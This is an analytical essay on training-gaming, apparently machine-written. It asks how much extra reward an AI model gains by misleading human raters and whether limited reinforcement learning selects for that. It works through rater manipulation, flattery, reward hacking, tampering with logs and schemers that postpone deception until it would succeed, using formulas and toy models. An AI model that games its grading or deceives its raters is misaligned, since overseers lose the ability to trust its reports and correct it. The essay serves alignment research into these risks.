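# How much extra reward training-gaming earns, and whether limited training selects for it

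## The claim and the quantities it depends on

Training-gaming is behaviour in which an AI model chooses its actions for the reward it expects them to earn in training, even when it knows its designers intended something else. It can arise because developers train language models partly on human ratings. People rate a sample of the model's answers, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. Raters make mistakes, so an answer that misleads them can earn a better rating than an honest one. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, argued that a capable model which understands its training and aims at high ratings will therefore collect more reward than an honestly helpful model, and that training will push models towards training-gaming. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) gave a peer-reviewed version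 of the claim in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, calling the behaviour "situationally-aware reward hacking".

The claim's implications depend on how much extra reward training-gaming earns. Training would almost certainly select for an advantage of a tenth of the reward scale, but one of a few thousandths might be too small to matter next to the many other things that affect a model's score.

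### How training on human ratings works

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a reward model to those judgements. This second model predicts how people would rate an answer, so nobody has to read every answer generated in training. In the last step, which repeats many times, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

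The reward model usually rests on a simple formula from statistics, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two rewards are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of picking A. That chance rises to about 73% if A's reward is one point higher and about 88% if it is two points higher. The gap between the rewards equals the log-odds that the rater picks A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the rater picks A to the probability that the rater doesn't. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the gaps.

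A model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible answer to each prompt. The last step of RLHF optimizes the policy for average reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is imperfect, and that a policy that drifts too far may exploit its weaknesses instead of improving. Algorithms differ in how they turn scores into updates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, samples several answers to one prompt, compares each answer's score with the average of the others, and makes the answers that score above that average more likely.

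RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on code. A "grader" is any source of reward, whether a person, a reward model or a program. An episode is one attempt at one task, ending in a score.

### Situational awareness and training-gaming

A model can aim at its ratings only if it has some grasp that ratings exist. A model has situational awareness to the extent that it knows it is a model in training and knows how people or programs judge its outputs. Cotra places the simple programs that control video game characters at the bottom of the scale. Dogs, which may wait to steal food until nobody is looking, are further up, followed by schoolchildren, who can reason about their teachers. A university student who knows how a professor's politics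 affect the marking of essays is near the top.

Ngo and colleagues treat situational awareness as a skill that researchers can test through behaviour, so calling a model situationally aware doesn't imply that it is conscious. They report that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its architecture and training. Answering such questions is a weaker achievement than using the knowledge unprompted. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) draws a related distinction between general knowledge of how machine learning works, which models absorb from their training text, and a model's knowledge of where it fits into that picture. Carlsmith thinks advanced assistants will probably acquire both, but is less sure about the second.

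A training-gaming model understands its training process and also aims for reward. Carlsmith compares it to an engineer who works for good performance reviews, while a colleague simply tries to make good widgets. The engineer might value the reviews for their own sake or as a way to get a raise. A model could likewise pursue reward as a final aim or as a means to something else, and Carlsmith calls a model that seeks reward to gain power later a schemer. Carlsmith's definition of training-gaming also covers a model that aims for reward in a training process where reward never diverges from the designers' intentions. That model would earn no extra reward by gaming its training, so the extra reward depends on how often reward and intentions diverge.

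### The reward advantage

The reward advantage, D, is the training-gaming policy's average reward across all training tasks minus the honest policy's. The honest policy tries to do what the designers intend and does not mislead its raters.

On most tasks the two policies may well behave alike. If a user asks for a working sorting function and the tests are sound, the best-rated action is to write one. The policies part in a conflict episode, where the highest-rated action differs from the honest one. This might be a question on which the rater holds a false belief and the model knows better, or a research summary whose gaps the rater has no time to find. If the policies differ only there, the reward advantage is

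D = f × [(1 − d) × g − d × L] − c.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| f | Share of training episodes that are conflict episodes | 5% |
| g | Reward gained over the honest answer when the model misleads its raters | 0.2 |
| d | Chance that the raters catch the attempt | 10% |
| L | Reward lost, against the honest answer, when they catch it | 0.5 |
| c | Average cost per episode of extra reasoning and misjudged graders | 0.002 |

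The values in this example are invented and only show how the quantities combine. Reward is on a scale from 0 to 1. In a conflict episode, the training-gaming policy misleads its raters without being caught nine times in ten, which adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to its expected reward. The raters catch it one time in ten, which subtracts 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The expected gain in a conflict episode is therefore 0.13. Conflict episodes make up a twentieth of training, so the gain averages 0.0065 across all episodes. Subtracting a further loss of 0.002 leaves D = 0.0045, or 0.45% of the scale.

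The expected gain inside a conflict episode is almost thirty times the average advantage, D. An algorithm such as GRPO does not use this average. It compares answers to the same prompt, and on a conflict prompt a misleading answer earns 0.2 more reward than an honest one. Training can therefore strongly favor misleading answers on a few prompts even when D is small.

The sign of D is no more certain than its size. With the other values unchanged, D falls to zero if the chance of being caught rises from 10% to about 23%, or if conflict episodes make up only 1.5% of training. A policy that perfectly judged its chance of being caught would avoid the first problem by misleading only where it expected that to earn more reward, and otherwise answering honestly. The bracket in the formula could then never be negative, so D could fall below zero only because of c. Cotra in effect treats c as negligible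 when she writes that honesty can at best tie with playing the training game.

Whether c is negligible is an open question. Part of c comes from the effort of reasoning about the grader. In Carlsmith's toy calculation for schemers, a network can perform at most 10,000 sequential steps of computation per input, and deciding to pursue reward takes at least ten of them, or roughly 0.1% of the computation available for the task. The loss of reward could be smaller or larger, depending on how much the extra computation would have improved the answer. A model that values reward as a final aim would also skip part of the reasoning, since it has no further goal to reason back from. The rest of c comes from mistakes, since a model may see a grader where there is none or misread what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026)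 notes that the written reasoning of current frontier models suggests they do make such mistakes.

### Habits, hacks and general reward-seeking

A model can earn the extra reward in conflict episodes without gaming its training. At least three things inside a model could produce the same score.

The simplest kind is a learned habit, and the standard example is flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse mathematically how it grows. Raters who favour agreement pass that bias on to the reward model. If answers that endorse the user's stated belief then earn a higher learned reward on average than answers that do not, optimisation makes endorsement more common. The model doesn't need any concept of a rater for this to happen.

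Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, whether or not the model reasons about the grader. Each hack depends on a specific flaw. Ngo and colleagues recount an early experiment in which human feedback was supposed to teach a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked to the human judges like a successful grasp. It had no model of the people watching through the camera, and its trick would have been useless on any other task. A coding model that writes the expected test outputs straight into its program does something similar.

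A reward-seeker is a model with a general policy of doing what it believes its grader rewards, whether as a final aim or as a means to another. Højmark and colleagues use the term somewhat more broadly than training-gaming, since they also include models that seek approval from evaluators or monitors after training has ended. They exclude policies that earn high reward without representing the grader. They also distinguish reward-seeking from metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. A model can reason at length about how a grader will score it and then ignore the grader, so such reasoning is not enough to establish what drives the model's choices.

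Evidence that training produces flattery is not by itself evidence that it produces reward-seekers. Suppose raters score flattering answers 0.2 higher. A model that flatters out of habit gains the 0.2, and so does a reward-seeker that has worked out what the raters like. Because their scores are identical, an update that depends only on scores cannot favour either. A rise in flattery shows that the raters rewarded it and that training responded. Testing whether it comes from a general motive requires changing what the model believes about the raters. If the model comes to believe that they dislike flattery, a reward-seeker should stop flattering them, but a model that flatters out of habit should continue.

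D compares the training-gaming policy with a perfectly honest one, but the more likely alternative is a mostly honest model with a few bad habits. In the worked example, a habit that misled raters in the same episodes and with the same success, but without reasoning about graders, would earn an advantage of 0.0065, compared with 0.0045 for training-gaming. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, call such a collection of narrow motives a kludge, and argue that a well-tuned one could earn as much reward as a reward-seeker. They also give a reason to expect training to favor the general motive. When a model has no tailored habit for a new kind of task but can tell what would score well, training strengthens whatever motive makes it act on that knowledge. The size of this effect depends heavily on how varied the training is, because if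 developers use only a handful of reward functions, one habit for each may be enough.

The difference would show up after training. In the follow-up essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen points out that a capable reward-seeker has reason to pursue reward in new ways as they become available, whereas a model with a few habits tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue strategies that had no precedent in those tasks.

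### What could blunt the advantage

A real reward advantage may not determine what training produces, because training can leave slack, which is room for models that earn less than the highest reward they could get. Carlsmith warns that arguments from small differences in reward are only as strong as training's sensitivity to them. Ratings also contain both noise and bias. Rater noise is random variation, as when a tired rater scores one answer too low and another rater scores a similar one too high, and it averages out over many ratings. Rater bias is systematic error, such as a shared preference for answers that agree with the user. Bias does not average out, so with more ratings the reward model only learns it more precisely, and the model being trained can learn to exploit it.

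The claim therefore depends on three questions. How much extra reward does training-gaming earn on realistic tasks, after subtracting the reward lost to detection and to reasoning about graders? How much does noise in human ratings obscure an advantage of that size? And does a training run of limited length select for training-gaming at all, and if so, does it select for a general motive to seek reward or only for the particular misleading habits that happened to earn it?

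## Arguments about how much more reward training-gaming earns

Cotra makes her argument through a story about an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma first trains Alex to predict and imitate, then applies reinforcement learning to a wide range of tasks, such as writing software, playing games and giving business advice. Much of the reward comes from human judgement. Cotra assumes that Magma is racing to build the most powerful model it can, that this method eventually produces a model that can do scientific research on its own, and that Magma takes only basic and obvious safety precautions. She makes the last assumption to simplify the story, not as a forecast, but her view of the reward gap depends on it.

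### From blind spots to lost reward

People make systematic errors when they judge a model's work, and Cotra expects Alex to know those errors well. Much of Alex's reward comes from people, and it has to understand machine learning to do research in the field, so she thinks it would understand its raters' psychology at least as well as Magma's engineers do. Alex can then predict when a rater's error will make a dishonest answer score higher than the honest one. Always answering honestly forgoes that extra reward, and training pushes Alex towards the answers that score higher.

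In a footnote, she explains that by calling Alex "incentivized" to play the training game, she means only that doing so would earn more reward than other patterns of behaviour. She treats whether training would find that pattern as a separate question, though she believes it would.

She gives three kinds of examples. First, the raters are wrong in some episodes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding or softening what it knew about the solar system than by stating it. Second, Alex could gently manipulate its raters by seeming more hard-working, kinder or closer to their politics than it is, much as a barista earns bigger tips by being more charming. Third, Alex could improve the results raters notice by causing harm they underweight. For example, it might make a supply chain more efficient from day to day but more vulnerable to rare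 shortages.

These examples would contribute to the reward advantage in different ways. A forbidden truth may come up rarely, but an honest model may lose a lot of reward when it does. A model can use charm in nearly every conversation, but it probably adds little reward each time. A rare shortage might not happen until long after the rating, so raters would have almost no chance of catching the choice that led to it. Cotra doesn't estimate how often any of these situations would arise in training, or how much reward they would affect. In the essay's *Appendices*, published on the blog Cold Takes, she also considers tampering, such as editing the logs that raters see. She regards this as more speculative, because the opportunities may be rare and Magma would probably penalize any tampering it discovered heavily.

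She thinks better oversight would change which tricks earn reward, but honesty still wouldn't earn the most. Suppose people who believe the Earth is flat ask Alex questions, and people who know it is round rate the answers. Alex would learn to tell the flat-earthers the truth. But even the best-informed raters Magma can find will make errors, and Alex could exploit those errors by always acting as if those raters were judging it. Magma might also stage fake opportunities to cheat and penalise Alex for taking them, but this would make Alex more careful wherever it suspected a trap. Ngo and colleagues similarly worry that penalising misbehaviour ends up rewarding misbehaviour subtle enough to escape notice.

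Cotra concludes that honesty can at best earn as much reward as training-gaming, and only if training contains no episode in which Alex could tell that misleading someone would earn more reward. Even then, she thinks training-gaming is the more likely result, though she doesn't defend that view in the essay. If reasoning about graders takes negligible computation, the claim that honesty can at best tie is close to true by definition, and it holds whether training-gaming earns more by a fifth of the reward scale or by a millionth.

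### Whether honesty earns significantly less

The size of training-gaming's reward advantage matters because Cotra allows that a small one might not be enough for training to select for it. One of the Cold Takes appendices considers the idea that telling the truth is more natural than lying, since a liar has to hold one set of beliefs and present another. Cotra writes that this effect could possibly outweigh the difference in reward if honesty earned "almost as much reward" as training-gaming. She expects honesty to earn "significantly less reward", because people have large blind spots.

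Her answer to a second idea also depends on size. Early in training, a model might try clumsy tricks, lose reward when raters catch it, and develop a lasting aversion to trickery, much as most children who learn not to steal keep to it as adults. Cotra doubts that such an aversion would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. (A third idea, that gradient descent tends to generalise well, concerns how training searches for a policy, not how much reward the policy earns.)

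She supports "significantly less" with her examples and an analogy with people, who often do lie when they have a lot to gain, as undercover agents do. The analogy depends on the gain being large, which is the point in question. She would change her mind if researchers showed that a model has some ability, rewarded it for using that ability, correctly predicted that it would do something else instead, and repeated this across many domains. Such results would bear on how reliably training finds rewarded behaviour, but they would not measure the size of the reward gap.

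Large blind spots do not by themselves imply a large reward advantage, partly because a model can exploit rater bias but not rater noise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if the raters' mistakes are only noise, a model may still do best by saying what it believes. Dishonesty starts to earn more reward when the model can work out what causes the mistakes.

A predictable error must also outweigh whatever the misleading answer loses in quality. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) makes this precise by comparing a policy's true performance, J, with the performance its evaluators perceive. Call the perceived performance minus the true performance the evaluation error, E. A misleading policy M then gets a higher rating than an honest policy H exactly when

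E(M) − E(H) > J(H) − J(M).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the honest policy's work is worth 0.80 and the misleading policy's is worth 0.70. Raters undervalue the honest work by 0.03 and overvalue the misleading work by 0.09, so the honest policy earns a reward of 0.77 and the misleading policy earns 0.79. The raters' errors favour the misleading policy by 0.12, but 0.10 of that only makes up for its worse work, so its reward advantage is 0.02, a sixth of the combined error.

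A serious failure can earn almost no extra reward, so the size of a failure can be a poor guide to the size of the reward advantage. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written policies in a simulated cleaning task, one that conceals dirt and one that carries it to a bin. Over 20 random layouts, the concealing policy averaged 24.0 points on the flawed reward and the honest policy averaged 23.9. On the true measure of cleaning, the concealing policy scored 0 and the honest policy scored 3.6. The reward gap of 0.1 is about 0.4% of the maximum reward and smaller than the honest policy's variation between layouts. The task is a toy world with no human raters and was built to have a flawed reward, so this result doesn't show how large the gap typically is.

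### The dispute over how strong the pressure is

A commenter on Cotra's essay using the name "Not Relevant" objected that Alex would learn how to please its raters before it understood much about its own training, because what people reward is not very complicated. Those habits would keep working afterwards, so training would put very little pressure on Alex to start valuing reward itself. Pleasing people and earning reward would require different behaviour only in rare events, such as an operator's error. The commenter added that many kinds of bad behaviour, including harming people and undermining overseers, would not raise a model's ratings.

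Cotra agreed that training would reward only fairly subtle misbehaviour while people kept close control. But she thought the pressure towards it was continuous, because in basically every complex episode a model could do a little better by thinking explicitly about reward and being slightly less than forthright. Alex could, for example, tell raters what they wanted to hear, play to their biases and cover up small shortcomings. A commenter, "Not Relevant", found this fairly convincing but asked whether a model would learn each trick as one more habit or work it out by reasoning about reward. The commenter had also asked for a fuller list of flaws in human feedback, to give a sense of how many more a longer search would find. Neither gave a number for how much extra reward training-gaming would earn.

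The advantage Cotra describes in her reply is smaller than the one in her medieval Church example, but it occurs in nearly every episode, so the total can be just as big. In the formula for D, a gain of 0.01 in 90% of episodes contributes 0.009 if raters never notice. Subtracting 0.002 for reasoning about graders and misjudging them leaves a D of 0.007, compared with 0.0045 in the earlier example.

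However, small gains are easier to wipe out. If a failed attempt loses 0.5 reward, as in that example, a trick that gains 0.01 stops raising average reward once raters catch about 2% of attempts. If raters deduct only 0.05 for mild flattery, the same gain lasts until they catch about 17%. The advantage from small tricks therefore depends heavily on how raters treat minor dishonesty, which Cotra's examples do not cover.

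Thinking about reward can also help a model earn more without dishonesty. A training-gaming model can work out that its raters like short answers with worked examples and supply them, but so can an honest model. Only the reward that comes from misleading raters counts toward the gap between the two models. Even if Cotra is right that thinking about reward increases it in nearly every complex episode, an honest model might still be able to earn most of that increase.

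### How the rules for giving reward change the gap

Another commenter pointed out that the gap depends on how people allocate reward. If a rater assigns a probability to every possible answer and gives more reward to answers that seem more probable, an honest model loses reward whenever the truth is surprising. The commenter proposed asking many questions at once and penalising any set of answers with a simple pattern that the rater would consider very unlikely. If the rater gives each of 100 separate statements a 70% chance of being true, about 70 should be true. A model that always tells the rater what seems most likely would endorse all 100 and incur the penalty. True answers would usually avoid it if the rater's probabilities are well calibrated.

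Real raters are not that well calibrated, and the commenter accepted that the scheme would not work as it stood. A simpler option was to train only on questions that raters can answer very confidently, but then the model would get no practice on anything that people find uncertain.

Cotra replied that the problem did not look obviously impossible. She listed further possible approaches, such as giving raters AI assistants, having models debate each other, and checking whether different versions of a model give consistent answers. She said her claim was that the gap is big under naive training, and she expected better methods to shrink it, though probably not to nothing. "Significantly less reward" is therefore a claim about naive training. Even if it is correct, it may not hold for a developer who takes more care.

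*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) gives a later example, in which careful design reverses the order. It analyses rewards based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that uses both an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and compares a group of responses to the same question. If the group is large enough and the other responses are honest, a response that follows the model's own judgement earns strictly more on average over questions than one that flatters, though the flattering response can earn more on a particular question. The paper also cautions that which response earns more does not determine where training ends up. An ideal training-gamer facing this reward would answer honestly too, so the outcome would be the tie that Cotra describes.

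Developers can also narrow the gap through inoculation prompting, which means rewriting the training instructions to match what the grader rewards. If the instructions say that only passing the tests matters, a program that hard-codes the expected outputs no longer violates them, so the task no longer produces a conflict episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that such techniques can bring models with aligned motives close to the highest reward available.

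### Honest models, flatterers and training-gamers

Cotra compares a training-gaming model with a straightforwardly honest and obedient one. When the researcher Alex Turner asked why training would produce a model that values reward for its own sake, she replied that her claim was about behaviour, and that working out how to get the most reward would beat strategies such as always doing the nice thing. But a mostly honest model that habitually flatters already collects some of the reward that a perfectly honest model gives up, so it has less to gain from explicit training-gaming.

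Let h be the share of the gain from conflict episodes that habits already collect, and suppose that the habits themselves cost nothing. In the earlier example, the gain averaged 0.0065 across all episodes and reasoning about graders cost 0.002. The further advantage of explicit training-gaming is then

0.0065 × (1 − h) − 0.002.

If habitual flattery earns half of the gain, training-gaming's advantage falls from 0.0045 to about 0.0013. If it earns more than about 69%, the habitual flatterer outscores the model that reasons about its graders. A study that found a large reward for flattery would therefore support Cotra's claim that honesty loses reward, but it would not show whether training-gaming earns more than habitual flattery.

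Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that training could also change a model's beliefs without changing its motives. Suppose a coding model loses reward because it declines to write a faulty test's expected output into its program. Training might teach it that the developers wanted it to do this. The model would then score as well on such tests as a training-gamer, without knowingly going against anyone's intentions.

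Some motives lead to exactly the same reward. Redwood Research gives the example of training with a single reward at the end of each episode, where a model that cares about the whole episode's reward behaves just like one that cares only about the reward credited to its current action. When motives tie like this, which one training produces depends on other properties, such as how simple each motive is.

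The best reason to expect explicit reasoning to keep earning more reward than habits is that habits do worse on unfamiliar tasks. In the Cold Takes appendices, Cotra argues that varied training makes it harder for a model to rely on memorised rules. Reasoning about how to get the most reward in the current episode would then work better, and its advantage would grow as the model encountered new situations more often. She grants that varied raters' errors might partly cancel out, but thinks some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. Conversely, she thinks developers could conceivably design a narrow set of tasks on which a simple rule of being helpful, honest and harmless always earned the most.

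Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising passages. A pattern that helps in many places receives more reinforcement overall than one that helps in a few.

Suppose, in the worked example, that habits collect 90% of the available gain on familiar tasks but only 10% on unfamiliar ones. With the other figures unchanged, explicit training-gaming earns more than habits once unfamiliar tasks account for more than about 26% of the available gain. The calculation holds fixed the reward lost to reasoning about graders, which favors training-gaming because a model is probably most likely to misread its grader on an unfamiliar task. The lead may also shrink with repetition, since further training on a task gives habits more time to form. The balance of these effects probably depends on how well the model reads new graders, and neither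 side's arguments include an estimate of that skill.

### Measurements the argument needs

The claim that honesty can at best tie needs no experiment, but the premises that determine the size of the gap are empirical.

| Premise | What would measure it |
|---|---|
| A model can predict its raters' errors | A model's forecasts of which answers raters will misjudge, on questions whose answers researchers already know |
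| Conflict episodes are common in training | A random sample of real training prompts, comparing the highest-rated answer with the highest-rated honest one |
| Misleading raters pays even after some attempts fail | Ratings of the same misleading answers before and after a careful audit |
| Reasoning about raters earns more than habit | Scores from the same graders for honest, habitually flattering and reward-maximising versions of one model, on familiar and unfamiliar tasks |

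Sampling matters most when estimating the share of conflict episodes. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favour agreement over correction on a nontrivial fraction of prompts that convey a false belief. Such a test can estimate the gain from one sort of misleading answer, but not how often these prompts occur in training, because the researchers chose prompts that contain false beliefs.

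The comparison between versions of one model is the hardest to do fairly. Researchers could instruct a model to get the highest rating it can, but if it follows this instruction clumsily, training-gaming's advantage will look too small. The honest version needs the same information about what raters like, because otherwise the measured gap would include reward it could have earned without misleading anyone. Researchers should give the flattering version its habits by training it on a separate set of tasks. A model told to flatter might reason about its raters to comply, and the comparison would no longer isolate what that reasoning adds.

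## How far limited training acts on a small reward advantage

Whether training acts on a small reward advantage depends on how much slack it leaves. In *On "slack" in training*, Carlsmith says training has low slack when it pushes relentlessly towards the highest reward a model can get, and high slack when it pushes less hard. If some kind of model would earn less reward than its abilities allow, that is a strong reason to expect low-slack training not to produce it. It is a weak reason when slack is high, because training could still produce models that fall short of their best possible reward.

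### What slack does and does not imply

Carlsmith compares a low-slack run to an intense financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind on profits. The employees who keep their jobs probably focus on profits, or on whatever their supervisors take to be profits. A high-slack run is more like a firm where people drink martinis at lunch, work on pet projects and only occasionally need to bring in some profit. He has no way to make the distinction much more precise, and thinks it could turn out to be misleading.

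Carlsmith also offers two biological analogies. If dopamine plays the role of reward in human learning, many people could get quite a bit more reward by pursuing their own pleasure more directly, but their brains don't push them very hard to do so. Evolution has also left people well short of the genetic fitness they could achieve. He leaves open whether the dopamine analogy is good, and adds that much longer selection might produce creatures that actively pursue genetic fitness. Similarly, a motive that is missing after a short training run could still appear in a longer one.

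Reducing slack doesn't rule out unintended goals that earn as much reward in training as the intended one. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in environments where coins are the only gold objects, a model that wants anything gold scores just as well as one that wants coins, however intense the training. The two behave differently only in a new situation, such as one where a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a coin. Low slack does select against a model that sometimes chases red objects or wastes time before going after the coins.

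Carlsmith guesses that reinforcement learning currently leaves more slack than pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives some indirect support, estimating that reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Carlsmith thinks developers could plausibly reduce slack by training for longer and on more data.

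Carlsmith warns against counting on slack to make models honest. Slack allows a model to be honest even if raters sometimes reward misleading answers, but it also allows many other departures from the highest-reward behaviour. People who hope for honesty despite these rating errors therefore need a separate argument that training tends towards honesty in particular, perhaps because honesty is simpler or more natural. He leans towards preferring less slack, since developers could then be more confident about what kind of model they will get.

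Elsewhere in the same report, Carlsmith applies the idea to the extra reasoning a schemer needs, which he estimates at roughly 0.1% of the available computation. A difference that small could easily matter much less than other factors, such as how much room the model has to write out its reasoning or how early developers stop training. Anyone who thinks so would keep the view they held before considering the difference.

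### Where the selection comes from

In the comments on Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Alex Turner asked where the selection for getting the most reward was supposed to come from. He doubted that designers would throw away a really impressive AI because it missed some reward on one step. Cotra replied that she meant selection by gradient descent, not by designers. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to a model's internal settings, or weights, in the direction that improves its score.

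The reply identifies the mechanism but doesn't answer part of Turner's objection. Gradient descent changes one model, using behaviour that model has produced, rather than picking the best from a population of finished models. Turner pointed out that some neuroscientists know stimulating the brain directly can produce a lot of reward, yet don't wire up their own brains. Knowing that an action would bring reward isn't enough to make an agent take it, and training cannot reinforce an action the agent never takes. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues more broadly that reward shapes how a trained model thinks and is not, in general, what the model aims at.

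Cotra's account requires only occasional attempts to grab reward. In the Cold Takes appendices, she argues that if a model grabbed reward even as an experiment, the next update would strengthen whatever inclination led it to do so. This answers Turner if such experiments happen often enough for training to build on them.

Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, argued that gradient descent might never reach competent training-gaming. It searches locally, along a nearly continuous path from a random model to a better one. If abilities also change gradually along that path, a model that manipulates people badly must come before one that does it well. Developers could make the clumsy version earn less reward than a random model by setting traps, penalizing visible manipulation and sometimes bringing in better raters at random. Gradient descent would then move away from manipulation before reaching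 the skilled version. Vendrov noted that virtually no one was doing this at the time.

Adam Jermyn replied that an ability could change continuously in the mathematical sense and still rise sharply over a very short stretch of training. Jermyn thought this especially likely for models with memory, which do much of their learning outside gradient descent. Vendrov thought it would be very surprising if a single update made a model much more capable, but would not stake humanity's future on that assumption and wanted evidence.

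A commenter called dsj described how a model could get past the barrier without a sudden jump. The model could consider deceiving its raters, correctly judge that it would probably fail, and behave honestly until its skills improved. Raters would then have no clumsy deception to punish. However, as dsj acknowledged, this assumes that the model is already trying to get reward, so it doesn't explain how that motive arose. Vendrov's barrier also depends on raters punishing early attempts at deception. They may well punish a crude lie, but mild flattery can earn reward from the first attempt, and a model could build on it gradually.

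### How training time depends on the advantage

A simple calculation makes slack more precise. Suppose the model uses one of two strategies in each episode, training-gaming with probability p and honesty otherwise. Training-gaming earns D more reward on average than honesty, and the constant a sets how fast training changes the model.

In the simplest case, each unit of training multiplies the weight of each strategy by e^(a × reward), then rescales the weights to sum to one. If training-gaming earns D more reward than honesty, each unit multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^(aD), which raises the log-odds of training-gaming by aD. Training-gaming therefore takes 9.2/(aD) units of training to go from a probability of 1 in 10,000 (log-odds of −9.2) to one half (log-odds of zero).

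A plain policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning, behaves differently. It adjusts the model's log-odds in proportion to how much the adjustment would increase average reward. Average reward equals the honest strategy's reward plus p × D. A small rise in the log-odds increases p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the log-odds rise at the rate

a × p(1 − p) × D.

To find the total time, write the starting odds against training-gaming as K to 1 and the log-odds as θ. Each small step dθ takes dθ/[aDp(1 − p)] units of training, and 1/[p(1 − p)] equals 2 + e^θ + e^−θ. Adding up the steps from θ = −ln K to θ = 0 gives

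time to reach one half = (2 ln K + K − 1/K)/(aD).

From 1 in 10,000, K is 9,999 and the total is about 10,017/(aD), over a thousand times as long as under the simpler rule.

| Starting probability | Time if log-odds rise by a × D | Time under a plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2/(aD) | 13/(aD) |
| 1% | 4.6/(aD) | 108/(aD) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2/(aD) | 10,017/(aD) |

The plain policy gradient is slow because a model learns only from answers it produces. If each update uses 1,000 answers, a strategy with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is missing from about nine updates in ten, and those updates cannot reinforce it. Raising the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes about half of the 10,017 units. Cotra may be right that a successful attempt reinforces itself, but the effect builds up very slowly when attempts are this rare.

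Suppose that, under a plain policy gradient, a strategy that earns 0.2 more reward in every episode rises from a probability of 1% to 50% in 100 updates. In the same run, a strategy with an advantage of 0.0045, the figure from the worked example, would need about 4,400 updates to make the same rise. If developers stopped after 1,000 updates, its probability would have reached only 1.3%. If it had started at 1 in 10,000, it would have needed about 412,000 updates to reach 50%.

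The calculation also gives a measure of slack, the smallest advantage that takes a strategy to one half before training ends. With 1,000 updates, a strategy that starts at 1% needs an advantage of 0.02. One that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs 1.85, which is more than the entire reward scale, so it cannot reach one half. Under the simpler rule, with the same benchmark, the two thresholds are 0.02 and 0.04. A training run can therefore take a common strategy with a small advantage to one half but leave a rare one with a much larger advantage below that level, a difference that the comparison with firms leaves out.

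Neither rule describes a real language model exactly. A model has billions of weights, and most of them affect many behaviours, so a rare strategy can become more common because training strengthened something related to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives some theoretical support for treating training as selection among strategies. It shows that, in a simplified case with one training prompt, an S-shaped growth curve closely approximates the effect of training over a limited range of computation. The proof assumes that training changes only how often the model uses each strategy, not how well each strategy answers. Noise in ratings and the way an algorithm rescales rewards also affect how quickly a small reward advantage takes effect.

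### What happens before the best strategy wins

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy gradient acting on a mixture of fixed policies eventually drives the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward to zero. The proof doesn't limit how long this takes, so a training run could end long before it happens.

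They also show selection in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, which they first trained to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answered questions marked "A" correctly and refused questions marked "B", while Bob did the reverse. After this training, the model used each character about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning on 480 prompts marked "A", rewarding only correct answers.

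The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked "A" and fell from 40% to zero on those marked "B", although the underlying questions were identical. The same pattern appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Selection was quick, but conditions favoured it because Bob earned nothing on the training questions and both characters were common from the start. We can't infer from this experiment how quickly training would act on a rare strategy with a tiny advantage.

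A strategy that earns less reward can also lead for a while. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, a model can fail a task, attempt it honestly or cheat. Failing earns nothing, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average because the model can do only 80% of the tasks, and cheating always earns 1.0. Each update to a strategy is proportional to its probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward.

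At first almost every attempt fails, so the average reward is close to zero and each strategy's update is roughly its probability times its reward. Honesty therefore gets the larger update if it starts out more than 1.25 times as common as cheating. Once honesty dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8 and cheating's advantage has shrunk to about 0.2. Cheating then grows slowly from a low level, but it still takes over with enough further training. A developer who stopped training while honesty dominated could easily mistake that for the end point.

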